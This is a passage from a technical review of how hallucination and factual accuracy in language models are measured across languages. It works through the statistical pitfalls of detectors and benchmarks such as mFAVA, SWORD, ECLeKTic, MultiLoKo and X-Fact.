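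The questions also differ by language, because they come from each language's own Wikipedia. The 1,991 Hebrew questions and 1,029 Sindhi questions cover different subjects, and the Hebrew ones may be harder. The references may differ by language too. According to the paper's appendix, they were article summaries (the text before the first heading). The detector is trained to mark unverifiable statements, so it may mark a true statement that is missing from a short summary.

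Small models may also write badly in Sindhi, and a detector trained on fluent text with a few inserted errors may not reliably handle vague or garbled answers. The researchers read 60 of the answers by hand, but only in German and Arabic. About 10% contained repeated words and sentences, and another 5% amounted to "I don't know".

The estimates for each model in each language are noisy. Their standard deviation across the five runs was often between 4 and 8 points, which is large compared with the differences between most languages.

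### Precision changes with how common errors are

A more basic problem is that the researchers measured precision on passages that GPT-4 had deliberately filled with errors, then applied that figure to answers that may contain far fewer. Even if the detector flags the same share of true tokens and the same share of false tokens in both kinds of text, its precision is lower when errors are rarer, because there are more true tokens to flag by mistake and fewer false ones to find.

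Suppose 30% of the tokens in the test passages are false, but only 5% of those in real answers. The detector finds 75% of false tokens and wrongly marks 10% of true ones. For every 1,000 tokens, the counts are:

| | Test passages | Real answers |
|---|---|---|
| False tokens | 300 | 50 |
| False tokens marked | 225 | 37.5 |
| True tokens marked | 70 | 95 |
| Precision | 76% | 28% |

The detector marks 132.5 of the 1,000 tokens in the real answers. With the test precision of 76%, the formula gives an estimated rate of 13.5%, almost three times the true rate of 5%. The correct precision of 28% would give 5%, but finding that precision requires labelling real answers.

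Suppose that the detector has the same recall in a second language but wrongly marks only 5% of true tokens. Its precision on the test passages is 87%, it marks 85 tokens per 1,000 in real answers, and the formula estimates a hallucination rate of 9.8%. The true rate is 5% in both languages, yet the first appears almost 4 points worse. Answers with no errors would score 10.2% in the first language and 5.8% in the second.

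These figures show that rates of 7% to 12% could consist largely of false alarms. They don't show how wrong the published estimates are, because the 30% and the false alarm rates are assumptions. If real answers contained more errors than the test passages, the estimates would instead be too low.

It is well known in statistics that precision depends on how common the thing being detected is. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) connects this to the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how common something is when interpreting a test for it. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that if a category made up the same share of new data as of the labelled data, one could report the labelled share without running the classifier. Likewise, when a detector raises any false alarms, the formula in mFAVA is exact only if real answers contain the same share of errors as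 the test passages, in which case the detector is unnecessary.

Training may add to the problem, because the mFAVA detector was trained on passages with several errors each and may mark too much text as hallucinated in answers that are mostly correct. In Mishra and colleagues' English data, about 40% of ChatGPT's real answers contained no errors. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) gives an example of the opposite error, in which a classifier trained where a disease is rare underestimates the disease where it is common.

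Comparisons between models in the same language are safer because the same correction applies to all of them. In the example with 10% false alarms, the formula would shrink the difference between two models by about a third but keep them in the right order, assuming the detector is equally prone to false alarms on both models' answers.

### Why the human labels don't settle it

Islam and colleagues defend their use of GPT-4's labels by comparing them with human labels. They estimated hallucination rates for three models in five languages, once with each set of labels, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.83. They take this as evidence that GPT-4's labels are good enough for the other 25 languages.

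But the annotators labelled the same error-filled passages, so the comparison tests whether it matters who marks the errors. It can't show what happens when errors are rarer.

A high correlation was also likely from the start. Both sets of estimates use the same detections in the same answers. The only difference is that each language has a different ratio of precision to recall. The ratios change the estimates as follows:

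| Language | Precision and recall, GPT-4's labels | Precision and recall, human labels | Change in estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 93%, 75% | 74%, 53% | +11% |
| Chinese | 80%, 66% | 71%, 54% | +8% |
| Turkish | 90%, 84% | 80%, 67% | +11% |
| Russian | 93%, 86% | 63%, 68% | −15% |
| German | 92%, 88% | 58%, 74% | −25% |

The choice of labels affects comparisons between languages. With GPT-4's labels, one German estimate of the hallucination rate is 11.5% and one Turkish estimate is 11.8%. With human labels, the same estimates are 8.7% and 13.2%.

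The human labels are also not fully independent of GPT-4's. Annotators had to reach 40% agreement with GPT-4 on ten samples to join the study. For the 50 passages that all five annotators in a language labelled, the researchers kept the labels of the annotator who agreed most with GPT-4. This makes the two sets of labels look more alike, though the choice is understandable because good annotators were hard to find and many left because the work was demanding.

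Labels on real answers would be a better test. In *When Models Lie, We Learn*, Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) built the detection dataset PsiloQA from models' own errors. They had 24 models answer questions about Wikipedia articles in 14 languages without seeing the articles, then gave GPT-4o the articles and had it mark the errors. This cost about $535, compared with $4,581 for mFAVA's human labels. On 100 English answers, GPT-4o's marks overlapped with human annotators' marks by 71%, while the annotators' marks overlapped with one another's by 77%.

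Marking a few hundred of mFAVA's real answers per language in this way would give the detector's precision and recall at close to the true error frequency. A larger random sample could replace the detector, because the share of marked tokens would itself be an estimate of the hallucination rate. GPT-4o's own mistakes would still affect these estimates, especially in languages it handles less well.

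Rykov and colleagues also show that a detector's measured quality depends heavily on the test text. The marks made by a detector trained on the English part of PsiloQA had a 58.5% overlap with the correct marks on one English test set, but only 14.3% on FAVA's own benchmark, which is also in English. Since scores can vary this much within English, a detector's results on GPT-4's artificial errors may be a poor guide to its results on real Hebrew answers.

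### Are detectors worse in low-resource languages?

If detectors worked equally well in every language, their false alarms would inflate all the rates by a similar amount, and the rates could still be compared across languages. The evidence is mixed on whether detectors are this consistent.

Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested three detectors on short and multiple-choice questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. One detector uses the answering model's internal activity, and the other two compare several answers to the same question. All three judge whole answers instead of single tokens. The models' accuracy fell sharply in the low-resource languages, but the drop in the detectors' performance was often several times smaller, and sometimes the detectors performed better than in English.

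This is encouraging, but false alarms remain a problem. Datta and colleagues measured how well a detector gives wrong answers higher suspicion scores than right ones. A detector can do this well in Bengali and still flag too many correct answers if its cut-off is wrong for Bengali. They also found that detectors trained only in English did poorly in other languages, which supports the decision to train mFAVA's detector on all 30 languages.

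*MultiHaluDet* (2026) reports a clearer decline across languages for another detector that uses a model's internal activity. On one dataset, with Mistral-7B, the detector scored 98.4% in English and 96.2% in French. Its scores were lower in Bengali and lowest in Amharic, one of the languages that had to be left out of mFAVA.

The pattern in PsiloQA is less consistent. The best detector's average precision, which summarises precision over all possible cut-offs, was 84.9 in English and 84.8 in Spanish, but 65.3 in Basque and 61.4 in German. German is a high-resource language, but it had the fewest training examples in the dataset, about 1,500 compared with nearly 23,000 for English. A detector's quality seems to depend on its training data as well as on how much text exists in the language, so false alarms could distort comparisons between languages for reasons unrelated to how much text each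 has.

### Much higher rates in Icelandic

Contrary to mFAVA's conclusion, Thoresen and Smart (2026) found in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* that hallucination rates were consistently higher in languages with fewer resources. Their benchmark, MultiWikiQHalluA, gives a model a Wikipedia passage and a question whose answer appears word for word in the passage. A detector then marks any tokens in the model's answer that the passage doesn't support.

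GPT-5-mini generated training data for the detectors by rewriting correct answers to include wrong facts, dates or numbers, most of them subtle. Thoresen and Smart released such data for 215 languages and detectors for 30 European ones, and have published results for four. The table shows the percentage of tokens that the detector marked and, in brackets, the percentage of answers with at least one marked token.

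| Language | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 12B | Cogito 32B | Cogito 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3 (7) | 1 (2) | 2 (3) | 1 (1) | 2 (3) |
| German | 9 (17) | 3 (4) | 5 (6) | 5 (6) | 5 (6) |
| Danish | 17 (52) | 8 (12) | 8 (13) | 7 (9) | 7 (8) |
| Icelandic | 36 (60) | 17 (26) | 20 (27) | 18 (18) | 15 (19) |

For the largest model, the token rate is 15% in Icelandic and 2% in English. The languages rank in the same order for every model, a much more regular pattern than any in mFAVA.

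The two studies measure different things, so their results don't directly contradict each other. MultiWikiQHalluA tests faithfulness to a passage given to the model, while mFAVA tests recall of facts the model learned in training. A model might have learned little about Iceland but still answer accurately from an Icelandic passage, or the reverse. The studies have only German in common, so neither can confirm the other's results for Icelandic, Hebrew or Sindhi.

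Tokenization may explain part of the Icelandic result. Models use tokenizers built mostly on high-resource languages, which split unfamiliar words into more pieces. Thoresen and Smart warn that this could inflate the rates in low-resource languages. If every word broke into twice as many tokens, the rate would stay the same, because the false tokens and the total would both double. The rate rises when false words break into more pieces than true ones, which could easily happen with names.

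For example, if 2 words in a 20-word answer are false and every word is one token, the rate is 10%. If the false words are names of four tokens each and the other words average 1.5 tokens, 8 of 35 tokens are false and the rate is 23%. Longer token sequences also give the detector more chances to mark a correct token as false, which increases the share of answers with at least one marked token. The mFAVA rates are also based on tokens, so they have the same weakness. Counting false words or characters would remove much of this weakness.

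False positives are probably the more serious concern. The figures in the table are raw detections, uncorrected for precision or recall. In Danish and German, the detectors labelled about 90% of test tokens correctly. Judging by their published scores, between a third and 45% of all the test tokens were false, which, as with mFAVA, is a much higher share than would be expected in real answers. The two detectors are almost equally accurate, which makes the difference between Danish and German a little more credible. Thoresen and Smart give no such scores for English or Icelandic, and they acknowledge that false positives may inflate the rates, particularly in low-resource languages.

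The Icelandic detector marked 15% of the tokens in the largest model's answers as hallucinated, and 36% in the smallest model's. If it wrongly marked 10% of true tokens, false alarms would account for most of the 15% but couldn't easily explain the 36%. The false alarm rate on the largest model's answers can't be much higher than 15%, because that figure includes every token the detector marked, rightly or wrongly. The smallest model therefore probably does have trouble with Icelandic, unless its answers are unusual in a way that causes more false alarms. The size of the gap is much less certain for the larger models.

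One possible cause of such false alarms is the training data, in which every correct answer is copied exactly from the passage. A detector trained on it may learn to mark any other wording as hallucinated. Icelandic nouns change their endings with their role in the sentence, so a model that answers in a full sentence may have to change the ending of a name. The answer would be correct, but the name would no longer match the passage. Native speakers could test this explanation by checking a few hundred of the marked tokens.

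## Testing the same fact in several languages

Pipelines and detectors can mistake a correct answer for a false one, and may do so more often in one language than in another. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by asking questions whose answers they already know, such as whether Croatia borders Bulgaria. The model's answer is very short, so they can check it without extracting claims or retrieving passages. If the model answers correctly in English but wrongly in Turkish, either the Turkish question is badly worded or the model has trouble accessing the fact in Turkish. A short Turkish Wikipedia page can't explain the difference, because the check doesn't use Wikipedia.

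Tests with short answers show little about a model's accuracy in long answers, where the model chooses which facts to include. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions with one correct answer each. The paper left open whether a model that improves on such questions also becomes more accurate in longer writing.

Multilingual tests of this kind began with fill-in-the-blank sentences. In mLAMA (Kassner, Dufter and Schütze, 2021), a model completes statements such as "The capital of Canada is ___" in many languages. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023) then measured how similarly a model ranks the possible answers in two languages. Their measure, RankC, compares the top answer, the top two, the top three and so on, and gives the most weight to the highest places. A model that ranks Ottawa above Toronto in English and Toronto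 above Ottawa in Spanish gets partial credit, because the top two answers are the same in both languages. RankC measures agreement, not accuracy, so a model that wrongly puts Toronto first in both languages can still get full credit.

### True statements and distorted ones

Most such tests check whether a model can find the right answer, but *SWORD* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether it rejects wrong ones. It uses 500 facts from Wikidata, each made up of a subject, a property and an object, and includes only facts whose parts have names in all eight test languages: English, French, German, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Korean and Japanese.

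They made four false versions of each fact by replacing the subject or the object. The replacement was either a random Wikidata entry or a related one, meaning an entry that fits the same property. This invented example shows the method:

| Version | Statement |
|---|---|
| Original | Washington, D.C. is the capital of the United States. |
| Random subject | Photosynthesis is the capital of the United States. |
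| Random object | Washington, D.C. is the capital of oxygen. |
| Related subject | Paris is the capital of the United States. |
| Related object | Washington, D.C. is the capital of France. |

If Wikidata listed a distorted version as a fact, the program drew another replacement. Wikidata is incomplete, so a few "false" statements may still be true. For example, the program could replace a singer's occupation with a related one that the singer also has but that nobody has entered.

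Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the facts and their distortions as sentences, which gave 2,500 statements in each language. Five models then judged each statement True, False or Unsure, and Unsure counted as wrong. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with English first and Korean second. The last column averages the score on true statements with the mean score on false ones, so a model that always answered True or always answered False would score 50.

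| Model | True statements | Random subject | Random object | Related subject | Related object | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | 79 / 76 | 73 / 53 | 74 / 64 | 75 / 52 | 78 / 55 | 77 / 66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80 / 88 | 70 / 25 | 67 / 35 | 77 / 29 | 76 / 30 | 76 / 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75 / 67 | 81 / 78 | 79 / 85 | 87 / 85 | 88 / 89 | 79 / 76 |
| Qwen3 8B | 61 / 40 | 83 / 89 | 82 / 92 | 84 / 88 | 88 / 91 | 73 / 65 |
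| Qwen3 14B | 58 / 22 | 64 / 77 | 68 / 78 | 69 / 75 | 72 / 79 | 63 / 49 |

Llama would score higher in Korean than in English on a test with only true statements. But it also labels about 70% of the false Korean statements as true, so it seems biased toward answering "true" in Korean. Qwen3 14B has the opposite bias and labels only 22% of true Korean statements as true.

Park and colleagues conclude that only Llama and Mistral show a gap between European and Asian languages. This holds only for false statements, and they warn that Qwen3 does well on those because it tends to answer "false". When true and false statements count equally, all five models do worse in Korean than in English, and only Gemini's drop is small. Unsure answers lower Qwen3 14B's scores, but even when they are excluded, its score falls from 79 in English to 61 in Korean.

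In the paper's most striking result, Llama's rejection rate for related distortions is 26 to 28 points lower in Korean than in German, although scores in the two languages differ by only about 5 points on a translated general-knowledge exam. The same adjustment, to balanced accuracy, reduces the gap to about 10 points. That is still about twice the gap on the exam, but much of the original difference comes from Llama's tendency to answer "true".

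In 59 of 80 comparisons, the models rejected related replacements at least as well as random ones, even though a random one like "the capital of oxygen" should be easier to reject than a related one like "the capital of France". Park and colleagues suggest that models rely on how familiar a combination of words is and behave erratically when it is nonsense. Another possible cause is that Gemini made some of the nonsense sound more reasonable when turning it into fluent sentences.

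Gemini may also have had an advantage in judging the sentences because it wrote them. The researchers know Korean and English well and speak conversational French and Japanese, so they couldn't check the German, Spanish, Italian or Portuguese sentences.

All the instructions were in English, even for Korean statements. This kept the wording constant, but the results may not carry over to requests written entirely in Korean, given how much the prompt's language mattered in Chataigner's study.

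### Which correct answers survive translation

Suppose a model judges 100 claims in English and in Spanish, with these results:

| | Right in Spanish | Wrong in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong in English | 10 | 10 |

Suppose a model judges 80 of 100 claims correctly in English and 70 in Spanish, with 60 judged correctly in both. The 10-point difference in accuracy doesn't show that the model misjudged 20 claims in Spanish that it got right in English. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) measures this loss with directional consistency, the share of claims judged correctly in English that the model also judges correctly in the other language. In this example, it is 60 ÷ 80, or 75%.

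Unlike RankC, this measure doesn't count the same wrong answer in both languages as a success. It also leaves out the 10 claims that the model got right only in Spanish, which makes English the standard. On true-or-false questions, a model that guessed at random in Spanish would still get about half of the claims it got right in English, so a score of 75% is halfway between guessing and perfect consistency.

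Ahmad and colleagues tested eight open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 1,500 claims, half of them true. The languages were English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. The instructions were in the language of the claim, but the models always had to answer TRUE or FALSE in English. Directional consistency averaged 84.3%, ranging from 71.5% for Mistral-7B to 90.3% for Qwen-32B.

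They also measured how strongly the model favored TRUE over FALSE for each claim, so that a tendency to answer "true" would not distort the results. Their main score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a stronger preference for TRUE than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC averaged 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the other languages.

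Most of the gap came from the smallest models. Llama-3B and Mistral-7B scored 0.116 and 0.130 lower outside English, while Qwen-32B scored only 0.006 lower. In Arabic, Llama-3B scored 0.523, barely better than guessing.

### Knowledge a model holds but does not express

A model that answers incorrectly in Arabic may still encode the fact internally. Ahmad and colleagues tested for this with probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to predict whether a claim is true from the numbers the model computes while processing the claim. They trained the probes on 750 claims and tested them on the other 750.

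| Language | Model's own answers | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.870 | 0.935 | 0.066 |
| Average of the others | 0.823 | 0.910 | 0.086 |

The probes did better than the models' own answers in every language. For Llama-3B in Arabic, where the model's own answers were close to chance, the probe scored 0.871.

The figures also show that the language gap has two parts of similar size. The probe scores 0.026 lower outside English, which suggests that the information inside the model is weaker there. The model's answers score below the probe by 0.086 outside English and 0.066 in English, which adds about 0.021 to the gap. This second part reflects information that the model seems to contain but doesn't use when it answers in another language.

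Probes can overstate how much factual information a model contains. They are trained on hundreds of labelled claims, so they may pick up patterns that the model itself never uses, such as which kinds of cities tend to be twinned. Getting the model to express factual information without training it on which claims are true would be stronger evidence.

Ahmad and colleagues attempted this with a method called RoSh. Suppose the model's activity for each claim is a point on a map, and the model answers "true" for points on the right. In English, true claims are on the right and false ones on the left. In Arabic, true claims are at the top and false ones at the bottom, so the model can't distinguish them by their left-right position. Rotating the Arabic points a quarter turn clockwise moves the true claims to the right and the false ones to the left, so the model can tell them apart.

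The real calculation works in thousands of dimensions. If h is the activity for an Arabic claim, RoSh replaces it with

h′ = (h − average for Arabic) × R + average for English

where R is the rotation that brings the Arabic points as close as possible to those of the same claims in English. The researchers computed R from 750 pairs of translated claims without using their truth labels. They did use the labels to choose where to apply the correction, at up to three of the model's layers.

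The average score outside English rose from 0.823 to 0.859, reducing the gap with English from 0.046 to 0.011. Llama-3B's score in Arabic rose from 0.523 to 0.841, and average directional consistency rose from 84.3% to 87.7%. When the researchers paired each claim with the wrong English claim before computing the rotation, the models did much worse than with no correction. The improvement therefore depends on matching the same fact across languages. A rotation can't add information about a claim, so some of the information behind the higher scores must already have been in the models.

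The paper reports that RoSh closes 75% of the gap on average, which appears too high. Its average for DeepSeek-67B seems to leave out Arabic, where the model scored 0.642 before the correction and only 0.658 after it. Including Arabic lowers the share closed for DeepSeek from 80% to about 22%, and the average across the eight models to about 68%. The division of the gap into two similar parts hardly changes.

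The claims are also much less varied than the paper suggests. All 1,500 follow one of 18 simple templates, and three of these, about twin cities, shared borders and official languages, account for 1,098 claims. None of the templates resembles a news story, although the paper describes the claims as a mix of fact-checked news and encyclopedic facts. RoSh also raised accuracy by 5.6 points on KLAR, another test of simple facts, so its benefit isn't limited to these templates, but its effect on political rumours or medical claims is unknown.

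### Training models to be consistent

von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, found a similar failure at the moment of answering. When they asked a model a question in Spanish whose answer was London, its later layers ranked the English word "London" highly but not the Spanish "Londres". The model had found the fact and failed to put it into Spanish.

To correct this through training, researchers turned 58,807 Wikidata facts into multiple-choice questions in 12 languages. They used two 7-billion-parameter models: OLMo 2, trained mainly on English, and Qwen 2.5, trained on more languages. Before this training, OLMo answered only 1.7% of the test questions correctly in all 12 languages, and Qwen 5.3%.

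The researchers compared four ways of training:

- SFT teaches the correct answer in each language separately.
- DCO brings the probabilities of the possible answers closer together across languages.
- CM-Align uses the model's English answers as a guide for the other languages.
- Their own version of GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, rewards each correct answer and adds a bonus if all 12 are correct. It concentrates on facts that the model gets right in some languages and wrong in others.

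The table shows the change in percentage points. "Choice" is accuracy on the multiple-choice questions in nine high-resource languages, "all 12" is the share of questions answered correctly in every language, and "free" is accuracy on KLAR, where the model has to produce the answer itself.

| Training | OLMo: choice | OLMo: all 12 | OLMo: free | Qwen: choice | Qwen: all 12 | Qwen: free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
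| SFT | +4.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 | +6.9 | +3.4 | +2.8 |
| DCO | +0.9 | +4.7 | +6.3 | +5.2 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| CM-Align | +3.1 | +2.6 | +11.8 | +2.9 | +1.6 | +5.6 |
| GRPO | +2.7 | +0.2 | +8.4 | +5.2 | +2.4 | +9.4 |

No method was best on every measure. DCO made Qwen the most consistent on multiple-choice questions but didn't improve its free-form answers, perhaps because it mainly shifts probability among answers already provided. English answers were a better guide for OLMo, whose English is far stronger than its other languages. Even after the best training, each model answered fewer than 12% of the questions correctly in all 12 languages.

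A further experiment shows that multiple-choice scores can understate a loss of accuracy. The researchers gave both models extra training on translated TED talks before applying any of the other methods. OLMo's multiple-choice accuracy barely changed, but its free-answer accuracy fell by 7.5 points. Qwen lost 5.2 points on multiple choice and 8.8 on free answers. Chatbot users rarely provide four options to choose from, so the free answers are the better guide to ordinary use.

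### Facts documented in only one language

The facts in these tests are mostly well known or available in many languages. A model may have learned the capital of France separately in English, Spanish and Korean, so consistent answers don't show that it transfers knowledge between languages. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, dealt with this by choosing Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. For example, of the 12 editions, only German Wikipedia had an article about Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German.

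They wrote 384 questions from such articles and translated each into the other 11 languages, with people checking the translations. They report two scores. Overall success is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly both in the language being tested and in the article's language. The transfer score counts only the questions that the model got right in the article's language, so it works like directional consistency, but with the article's language, such as German, in place of English.

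| Model | Overall success | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 67.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7% | 40.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.8% | 23.5% |

The transfer scores are slightly inflated because they seem to include each question in its original language, where transfer is 100% by definition. Without those cases, Gemini 2.0 Pro's score would be about 62%. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do considerably better.

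Knowledge moved more easily between languages with the same script. Gemini 2.0 Pro's scores ranged from 23.5% for Portuguese facts asked about in Japanese to 100% for German facts asked about in Indonesian, although there were only 16 German questions. Indonesian isn't related to German, but both use Latin letters. This agrees with the finding that models often fail to recognise a name in an unfamiliar script. Script doesn't explain everything, though, since transfer averaged 78.6% from Hindi and only 59.6% into Hindi.

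Hints raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's overall success rate somewhat, from 34.5% to 41.4% when the prompt named the article's language and to 47.4% when it also gave the article's title. When the prompt included the original text, the rate rose to 94.3%, even though the question and the text were usually in different languages. The model's main difficulty was therefore recalling the fact, rather than understanding the question or reading the evidence.

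Giving models source text works less well when the sources disagree. Ki and colleagues found that models given two conflicting documents tended to follow the one written in the language of the question.

### When the local language beats English

For *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025), people wrote 500 questions in each of 31 languages about topics that matter locally, such as a Swedish singer unknown outside Sweden. Translators then put the non-English questions into English. Hupkes and Bogoychev define the mother tongue effect as a model's score on questions in the local language minus its score on the same questions in English. The effect is positive when the model scores higher in the local language.

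| Model | Average score in the local languages | Mother tongue effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.4% | +6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34.3% | +6.4 |
| GPT-4o | 34.0% | +3.1 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 21.6% | −2.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, chat version | 10.1% | −5.4 |

For most languages and for the strongest models, answers were more accurate in the local language than in English, even though the same models are usually better in English. The advantage of using the language where a fact is best documented seems to outweigh the model's weaker command of that language.

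Asking in English worked about as well as asking in the local language, or better, mainly for languages where the models also scored poorly on the local questions. Hindi was an exception, since its scores were reasonable but still improved in English. Bengali shows the effect of weak language skills most clearly. Averaged over the models, it ranked 26th of the 31 languages when the questions were in Bengali, but 4th when the same local questions were in English. The models had apparently learned many of these facts but had trouble using them in Bengali.

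The effect also varies between languages for a single model. Gemini 2.0 Flash did up to 16 points better in the local language and up to 10 points worse, so neither language is a safe choice for every question.

The paper's 24-point mother tongue effect for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is badly misleading on its own, because it arose when the scoring program didn't match the model's English answers correctly. The program accepts only answers that exactly match one on its list, and Claude scored 4.8% even on questions written in English. Hupkes and Bogoychev left Claude out of their analysis of transfer.

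They also measured consistency, the number of questions a model answered correctly in both languages divided by the number it answered correctly in at least one. In the Spanish example above, that would be 60 ÷ 90, or 67%. No model exceeded 46%. So even when a model scores about the same in two languages, it may be getting different questions right in each.

The scores for different languages are harder to compare because each language has its own questions. Tagalog came second of the 31 languages, probably because its questions were easier.

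### Errors in the translated questions

Using the same questions in every language solves that problem, but translation can make a question harder or even unanswerable. MultiLoKo includes both human and Google Translate versions of its English questions in its other 30 languages. All 11 models had lower average scores on the machine translations than on the human ones, by about 4.5 points for GPT-4o and 4.4 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For individual languages, the loss was as high as 22 points. A researcher who relied on machine translation could therefore report a gap of four or five points between languages that comes from the translation rather than the model's knowledge.

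The harm from machine translation varies by language. In Russian, Swedish and Urdu, the models did slightly better on average with the machine translations. The models' ranking hardly changed, so machine-translated questions are much safer for comparing models than for comparing languages.

Templates also cause errors, and may have done so in Chataigner's Polish prompts. Ahmad's Polish claims contain "z Bułgaria" where a Polish speaker would write "z Bułgarią". Goldman's experiment with the original text helps check translation quality. If a model answers 94% of translated questions correctly when given the evidence, few of the translations can be unusable.

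Even a well-translated test keeps the subjects chosen for the English original. Hupkes and Bogoychev compared each model's scores on local questions with its scores on English questions that people had translated into the same language. Depending on the language, GPT-4o scored up to 22 points higher on one set or up to 14 points higher on the other. A test translated from English can therefore make a model look much better or much worse in a language than questions its speakers might ask would.

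### Newer models on local questions

The most recent scores come from *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which follows SimpleQA's format. Native speakers wrote its 1,064 questions in 11 languages, including Thai, Korean, Malay and Indonesian. The questions cover local history, customs, beliefs, language and culture. Chen and colleagues tested 21 models, five of which are shown here.

| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Correct when it answered |
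|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 2.6% | 29.6% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 1.7% | 43.2% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50.4% | 1.6% | 48.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 17.8% | 34.1% | 58.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 38.8% | 21.7% | 64.5% |

Claude Opus 4.7 gave the fewest correct answers of the five models and the fewest wrong ones, because it declined to answer more than a third of the questions. Someone who prefers no answer to a false one might choose it over GPT-5.5, which was wrong twice as often.

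The scores are low partly because the researchers tried the questions on three models while building the test, and had people review, revise or replace many that proved easy. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the answers, including its own. It compared them with a known correct answer, which makes favouritism less likely than when a model judges from memory.

When each question appears in only one language, a low score in Thai could come from the language, the subject or harder questions. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) partly separates these causes by testing nine languages on both global facts and facts specific to each language. A model that does well on global facts in Thai but badly on Thai history probably lacks knowledge of that history. If it does badly on both, the problem is more likely to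 be the language itself.

*KoSimpleQA* (2025) reports that models rank very differently on Korean facts than on tests centred on English, so the best model on an English test may not be the best choice for a Korean speaker asking about Korea. The paper also reports that reasoning before answering may narrow the gap between languages.

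## Verifying published claims in many languages

Most of the statements in those tests come from databases and follow simple patterns. Professional fact-checkers publish verdicts on messier claims, such as politicians' statistics and health rumours. Researchers can give a model one of these claims, with or without evidence, and compare its verdict with the fact-checker's. This tests only the scorer, because there is no long answer to split into facts and the researchers can supply the evidence.

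Published claims are harder to judge than most facts in a biography. Fact-checkers choose claims that people dispute, and many of these are partly true. A model that does badly on them might still be able to check whether Satyajit Ray was born in 1921.

### X-Fact

For *X-FACT*, Gupta and Srikumar (2021) collected 31,189 claims in 25 languages from fact-checking websites. They left out English because earlier datasets covered it. Each website has its own rating scale, so they translated the ratings and mapped them to seven labels, five ranging from "true" to "false" and two for unverifiable and other claims. They dropped 54 websites where a single label made up more than 80% of the verdicts.

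The dataset has three test sets. One uses the same languages and websites as the training data, another uses the same languages but different websites, and the third uses languages absent from the training data. The usual score is macro-F1, the average of each label's F1 score, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

The best system in 2021, built on a small multilingual model called mBERT, scored 41.9% on the test set with familiar languages and websites and about 16% on the other two test sets. Always answering "false" scored 6.9% on the first set.

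Evidence contributed little to these results. A version given only the claim scored 38.2%, so it had learned to guess verdicts from wording. Adding details such as the speaker and the website raised the score to 39.4%, and adding five Google search snippets per claim raised it to 41.9%. The snippets were often too short to help. Gupta and Srikumar examined 100 Hindi claims and found enough evidence in the snippets for only 45% of them, compared with 83% in the full web pages.

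Later results fit this explanation. *SEEK* (2026) extracts longer, coherent passages from full documents. With a LLaMA model, it scored 67% on familiar languages and websites, 41% on new websites and 30% on new languages.

### Four languages with the same kind of evidence

Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, controlled the evidence more closely. Shah took 190 claims in each of four languages from EuroVerdict, a dataset of European fact-checks, and used the fact-checkers' articles as evidence. GPT-4o-mini first removed the sentences that revealed the verdict. Two small models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, then read each claim with its article and answered "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence".

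| Language | Claims labelled "refuted" | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 181 of 190 | 80.0% | 58.4% |
| German | 109 of 190 | 70.5% | 63.7% |
| Greek | 161 of 190 | 24.7% | 46.8% |
| Romanian | 171 of 190 | 17.9% | 34.2% |

Llama scores 62 points lower in Romanian than in English. Shah plausibly links the drop to the smaller amount of training text in Romanian, but the labels make the scores hard to interpret. In these four languages, no claims are labeled "supported" and most are labeled "refuted", so accuracy depends heavily on how readily a model answers "refuted".

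Suppose a model ignores the evidence and answers "refuted" at random, 80% of the time in English and 18% of the time in Romanian. On refuted claims, those percentages would also be its accuracy, almost exactly like Llama's, although it can't tell true claims from false ones in either language. A test that also contained supported claims would show this, because the model would reject true claims as often as false ones.

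A different mix of labels can also create a gap by itself. Suppose another model correctly judges 80% of refuted claims and 40% of the rest, in every language. With Shah's claims, it would get these results:

| | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted claims judged correctly | 145 of 181 | 87 of 109 |
| Other claims judged correctly | 4 of 9 | 32 of 81 |
| Accuracy | 78% | 63% |

The model is equally good in both languages but appears 15 points worse in German.

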